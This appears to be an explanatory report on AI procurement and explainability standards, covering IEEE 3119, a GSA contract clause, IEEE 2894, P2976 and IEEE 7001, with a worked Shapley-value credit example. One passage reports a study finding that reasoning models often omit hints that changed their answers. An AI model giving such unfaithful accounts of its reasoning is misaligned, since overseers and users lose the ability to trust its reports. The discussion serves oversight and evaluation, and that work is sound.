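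During solicitation preparation, a buyer could make disclosure a condition of bidding. It could also let vendors answer sensitive questions in confidence where public-records law permits, which might produce fuller answers than a public register. During solution evaluation, the buyer could run a test on its own cases instead of relying on a vendor's claim of "90% response accuracy". If the test comes before the contract, the buyer can negotiate terms about the faults it found and avoid some of the regrets that city employees described. The buyer would then use monitoring to deal with harms that testing did not reveal.

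The standard is much less effective for purchases that skip the formal process. To cover them, a city would need a separate rule that sends every AI tool to a short review, whatever its price. Three of the cities in Johnson and colleagues' study had set up AI reviews outside formal purchasing. A governing body could make such a rule as part of its wider oversight and reserve the full six processes for riskier systems. Lack of expertise is also a limit, since a scoring rubric is of little use to a small town where nobody can judge the answers.

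### Binding terms in US federal contracts

IEEE 3119 is voluntary, but binding US federal terms for part of the market took effect on 19 October 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many federal agencies buy from, issued a clause for purchases of large language models and products built on them. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA used a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulation that remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule.

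The final GSA clause applies only where a language model handles government data, but its terms go well beyond data protection, which was GSA's stated purpose for the earlier draft. Vendors must tell the government within seven days about a material change that significantly increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or degrades performance. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend use of the model at any time. Vendors must also report material violations of the clause within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, whereas city staff who buy below a cost limit usually have to accept the vendor's terms.

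The clause settles many points that a buyer would otherwise have to negotiate, but it does not help an agency decide whether it needs a language model. IEEE 3119 starts with that decision and covers many more kinds of AI, but it gives buyers no power over a vendor that refuses their terms. A federal agency could sensibly use both. The clause would not protect a city with a pothole detector, because it covers neither city contracts nor image recognition without a language model. The city could copy the wording on notice and suspension into its own contract, but the vendor would have to want the city's business enough to accept it.

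## Explainability: IEEE 2894 and the P2976 project

After testing and buying an AI product, an organization still has to answer people who ask why the system made a particular decision. Explainability is the degree to which someone can give the reasons for an AI system's output in a form that a particular audience understands. IEEE has a guide to explainability, IEEE 2894-2024, and is developing a standard, P2976.

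### Explainability, transparency and accuracy

A March 2025 draft of the technical specification TS 6254 defines explainability in relation to "a given human audience" (ISO/IEC, 2025), so a system can be explainable to its engineers but not to anyone else. The draft treats transparency as communicating appropriate information about a system, such as its data sources, performance and limitations. A lender that publishes all ten million parameters of its credit model is very transparent, but an applicant who reads them will not learn why the lender refused her.

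Accuracy is how often the output is right, which is different from explainability. A model may predict loan defaults well for reasons that nobody can state. A lender's rule that refuses everyone under 25 is easy to understand but probably predicts repayment poorly.

IEEE's own standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001, differs from this by treating explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can understand. A buyer who asks for an "explainable" system should therefore say which definition it means.

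A local explanation covers one output, such as a single refusal, and a global explanation covers how the model works in general. An applicant who is refused wants a local explanation. A regulator looking for discrimination also needs a global one, because the overall pattern of refusals can look unreasonable even if each refusal looks reasonable.

Some models can be understood just by reading them, such as a table that adds 10 points for a steady job and subtracts 20 for a missed payment. For a large neural network, someone has to analyse the trained model and write a separate explanation, called a post-hoc explanation. Because it is separate, it can describe the model incorrectly.

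The ISO/IEC draft allows this kind of error. Under the draft, an explanation can be either a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a justification, which gives sufficient grounds for the decision whether or not they affected it. A lender could therefore tell an applicant that she had too much debt when the model had relied on her postcode, as long as the debt would have been enough for a refusal.

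### Who wrote IEEE 2894 and what it covers

WeBank, a Chinese digital bank, led the project. Cheng (2020) reported in *Project to set standard on Explainable AI approved* that 21 institutions joined the working group's first meeting that July, including Tencent, Huawei and the retailer JD. The group elected Lixin Fan of WeBank as chair and the chief data officer of China Asset Management as vice-chair. The finance industry clearly had a large part in starting the project, though attendance at one meeting does not prove that a company helped write the standard.

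*Applications of Explainable AI for 6G* (2021) reports that the Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee approved the project in 2020, so the June 2023 authorization in IEEE's record cannot be the original. A reseller lists the guide's release date as 30 August 2024 and sells the PDF for about €78.

In software engineering, an architectural framework is usually a set of conventions for describing how systems of a certain kind fit together. IEEE seems to use the term more loosely here. IEEE SA's summary doesn't fully define it, but refers to a "technological blueprint" for building, deploying and managing machine learning models with explainability methods. The framework is probably an organized map from needs to methods to evaluation rather than a design that programmers can install.

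The published scope covers the explanations that different uses (such as healthcare and finance) require, the tools that can provide them, and measures for evaluating the result (IEEE, 2024).

The project's statement of purpose in IEEE's *Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists end users, decision makers, regulators and system developers as audiences. A developer may want to find a bug, and a loan officer may want to know how far to rely on a score. The loan applicant is harder to place in these groups because the officer, not the applicant, uses the system. ISO/IEC's draft lists the "AI subject" as a separate stakeholder. The published purpose of IEEE 2894 refers to all stakeholders, which would include the applicant.

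IEEE says its guidance covers types of explainability methods and the situations each type suits, but its public descriptions do not list the types. ISO/IEC's draft sorts methods into four groups, one example of such a classification. The examples and uses in the table are illustrative.

| Group in the ISO/IEC draft | Example | Where it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical analysis | Remove one part of a model and see what changes | An engineer tracing an error |
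| Post-hoc interpretation | Estimate how much each factor moved a score | A lender explaining a complex model it already uses |
| Inherently interpretable components | A short points table or set of rules | A decision that staff must be able to check by hand |
| Architecture- and task-driven methods | Have the system produce its reasons along with its answer | A system that writes text or works in several steps |

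For evaluation, the published scope mentions availability, resiliency, accuracy, safety, security and privacy. These are sensible to check because making a model explainable can worsen some of them. A lender that swaps a complex model for a readable one may lose accuracy, and a detailed explanation may reveal someone else's data or help a competitor copy the model. But none of the six measures tests whether an explanation is true to the model or whether anyone understood it. IEEE introduces the list with "such as", so the guide may contain other measures. A buyer should check whether it does before relying on it for evaluation.

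### An illustration: explaining a credit score

The following example does not come from the guide. A lender's model gives an applicant a score of 50 with no information about her, 60 with only her income, 30 with only her debt, and 35 with both. The lender wants to divide the change from 50 to 35 between income and debt.

The difficulty is that a factor's effect depends on when the lender adds it. If income comes first, it raises the score by 10, and debt then lowers it by 25. If debt comes first, it lowers the score by 20, and income then raises it by 5. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, average each factor's effect over all the possible orders:

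- Income: (10 + 5) / 2 = +7.5
- Debt: (−25 − 20) / 2 = −22.5

The two values add up to −15, which is exactly the change in the score.

The applicant learns that her debt hurt her three times as much as her income helped. The calculation compares the model's results with and without information about her debt. Having no debt is different from having an unknown debt, so the calculation does not show that paying it off would gain her 22.5 points. To tell her what would change the result, the lender has to run the model again with a smaller debt.

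An auditor could collect these values for 10,000 applicants and see whether debt counts more heavily against one group than another. The values would not show whether debt predicts default, or whether it is a proxy for something the lender cannot legally use.

The averages don't show an engineer that income and debt interact. Income adds 10 points on its own but only 5 when the debt is also included. A simpler model that always added 7.5 points for income and subtracted 22.5 for debt would produce the same explanation for this applicant, so an engineer needs the four original scores to tell which model is running.

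The starting score of 50 is also partly a choice. Most models cannot run with a factor missing, so the software usually fills the gap with values from other people, and a different comparison group would give different results. The number of combinations also grows quickly, from four with two factors to more than a million with 20, so software often estimates the values instead of calculating them exactly.

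### P2976: requirements for the word "explainable"

A lender could publish such figures and call its product explainable, and a guide would not settle whether the claim was fair. IEEE opened P2976 partly for that reason. *Standard for XAI* (2021), IEEE's original authorization for the project, notes that many products are claimed to be explainable and that no standard offers a general way to classify them. IEEE Toronto gives another reason, a social "right to explanation" for people such as rejected job or mortgage applicants.

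P2976 is still active but well behind schedule. The working group expected to send a draft to ballot in January 2024 and finish that July, but the AI Standards Hub still listed the project as "pre-draft" in July.

The project has also changed direction. It was originally meant to help engineers move AI systems from one implementation to another and to include an XML schema, a machine-readable format for the requirements. The current scope in IEEE SA's *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* omits the schema, and the new title replaces "Clarity and Interoperability" with "Requirements and Classification". The label itself remains, in two grades: partially explainable, and fully or strongly explainable.

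If explainability depends on the audience, a single label can hide the fact that a system is fully explainable to an engineer but not at all to the person it refuses. The scope does not mention audiences, but the draft could still require vendors to say to whom their system is explainable.

Some writers already treat P2976 as finished. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey of AI in wireless networks, calls it IEEE's "foundational standard" and lists use-case classes, fidelity and usability among its contents, although none of these is in IEEE's scope for the project. A vendor that claims to comply with P2976 today is claiming to meet requirements that IEEE has not approved.

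P3820, a narrower project, may be easier to complete. It would specify methods, indicators and procedures for evaluating explainability in anti-fraud systems, according to IEEE SA's *Standard for Explainability Capability Evaluation of Anti-Fraud Artificial intelligence (AI) Systems*. The audience for these explanations matters a great deal, because an explanation that helps an innocent customer unblock a payment can also help a thief work out what to change next time.

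### The testable levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021 sets separate levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. It covers chatbots and medical diagnosis systems as well as robots, and IEEE offers the text for free (IEEE, 2022).

In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues, who were members of the group that wrote the standard, describe the draft as it stood in 2021. The table follows their abbreviated version for robots.

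| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualization or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
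| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if...?" | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualizing the log |

An assessor checks whether a system has the feature that a level requires. In one of the paper's examples, a fictional robot teddy bear reaches level 2 for users because it has a manual and an interactive guide. It reaches only level 1 for the public, by announcing itself as a robot when it wakes. In another example, a company designing a vacuum cleaner for hospitals decides that users do not need levels 3 and 4 because the machine has only a few behaviours. The drafters advise choosing levels through an ethical risk assessment.

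A product complies if it reaches level 1 for one group, so a statement of compliance is almost worthless without the full set of levels. If the levels are applied loosely to the credit example, the Shapley values could help answer "why did you just do that?", but the applicant's question about paying off her debt is at level 4.

The levels are better at showing that an explanation exists than that it is correct. IEEE 7001 defines transparency as the transfer of honest information, but checking for a "why" function is much easier than checking its answers. The drafters knew of the problem, and *IEEE P7001* (2021) records a debate over whether a plain log was enough, since an explanation adds the system's own interpretation and could introduce errors.

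### Whether explanations lead to justified trust

The case for explainable AI depends heavily on trust, and IEEE SA's summary of 2894 describes "great hopes" for improving it. Trust is justified when people rely on a system more where it is right and less where it is wrong. Suppose loan officers review 100 scores, 20 of them wrong. If they catch 12 errors without explanations but only 8 with explanations, the explanations have increased trust in the wrong scores.

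Something like this can happen even to specialists. *IEEE P7001* cites a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which explainability tools led data scientists to be over-confident in a model. One of the two tools calculated Shapley values. An applicant or a loan officer is unlikely to read such figures more critically. The annex on limitations in ISO/IEC's draft has headings for over-interpretation, confirmation bias and excessive persuasion, so standards writers know the risk well.

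An explanation can also mislead because it is unfaithful to the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and checked whether language models mentioned them in their written reasoning. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Newer models have since replaced both, so the percentages may not hold today, but the experiment shows that a plausible account of a decision can leave out what caused it.

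Despite these findings, even an incomplete explanation can help a developer find a bug, which the developer can then confirm with a further test. The claim that explanations give ordinary users justified trust is much weaker. An organization that relies on that claim should test it by comparing how many errors its staff catch with and without explanations.

### How well a 2024 guide fits large language models

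The ninth draft of IEEE 2894 is dated 1 August 2023, according to IEEE's *Draft Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023). That was less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and the group had begun work three years earlier. A text of about 50 pages from that period is unlikely to cover much about explaining today's language models, let alone agents that work for hours and use other software.

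The approach in the credit example works poorly for language models. A credit model uses a fixed set of factors with clear meanings to produce one number, while a language model may process thousands of words and generate hundreds more. A word such as "not" means little apart from its sentence, so a score for each word would do little to explain why the model gave particular advice.

Unlike older systems, a language model can also explain itself in fluent prose. In 2021 IEEE 7001's drafters regarded answers to "why" and "what if" questions as beyond the state of the art in robotics. A chatbot now answers both immediately, so it seems to reach levels 3 and 4 with ease. But the hint experiment gives good reason to doubt that its answers always state the real reasons.

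The parts of IEEE 2894 about audiences and uses should stay useful longer than its catalogue of tools, because a patient and a regulator need different explanations whatever the model. The whole guide is probably still useful to a bank with an ordinary credit model. An organization that wants to explain a language model would do better to start with ISO/IEC TS 6254, which ISO/IEC (2025) published more than a year after IEEE approved its guide. Its draft, at least, covers systems that generate their own rationales.

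For agents, the investigators' column in IEEE 7001 may be the most useful part of these documents. A time-stamped log records what an agent received, which commands it ran and what it changed, without relying on the agent's own account. An insurer that lets an agent handle claims could keep such a log and check the agent's stated reasons against it.
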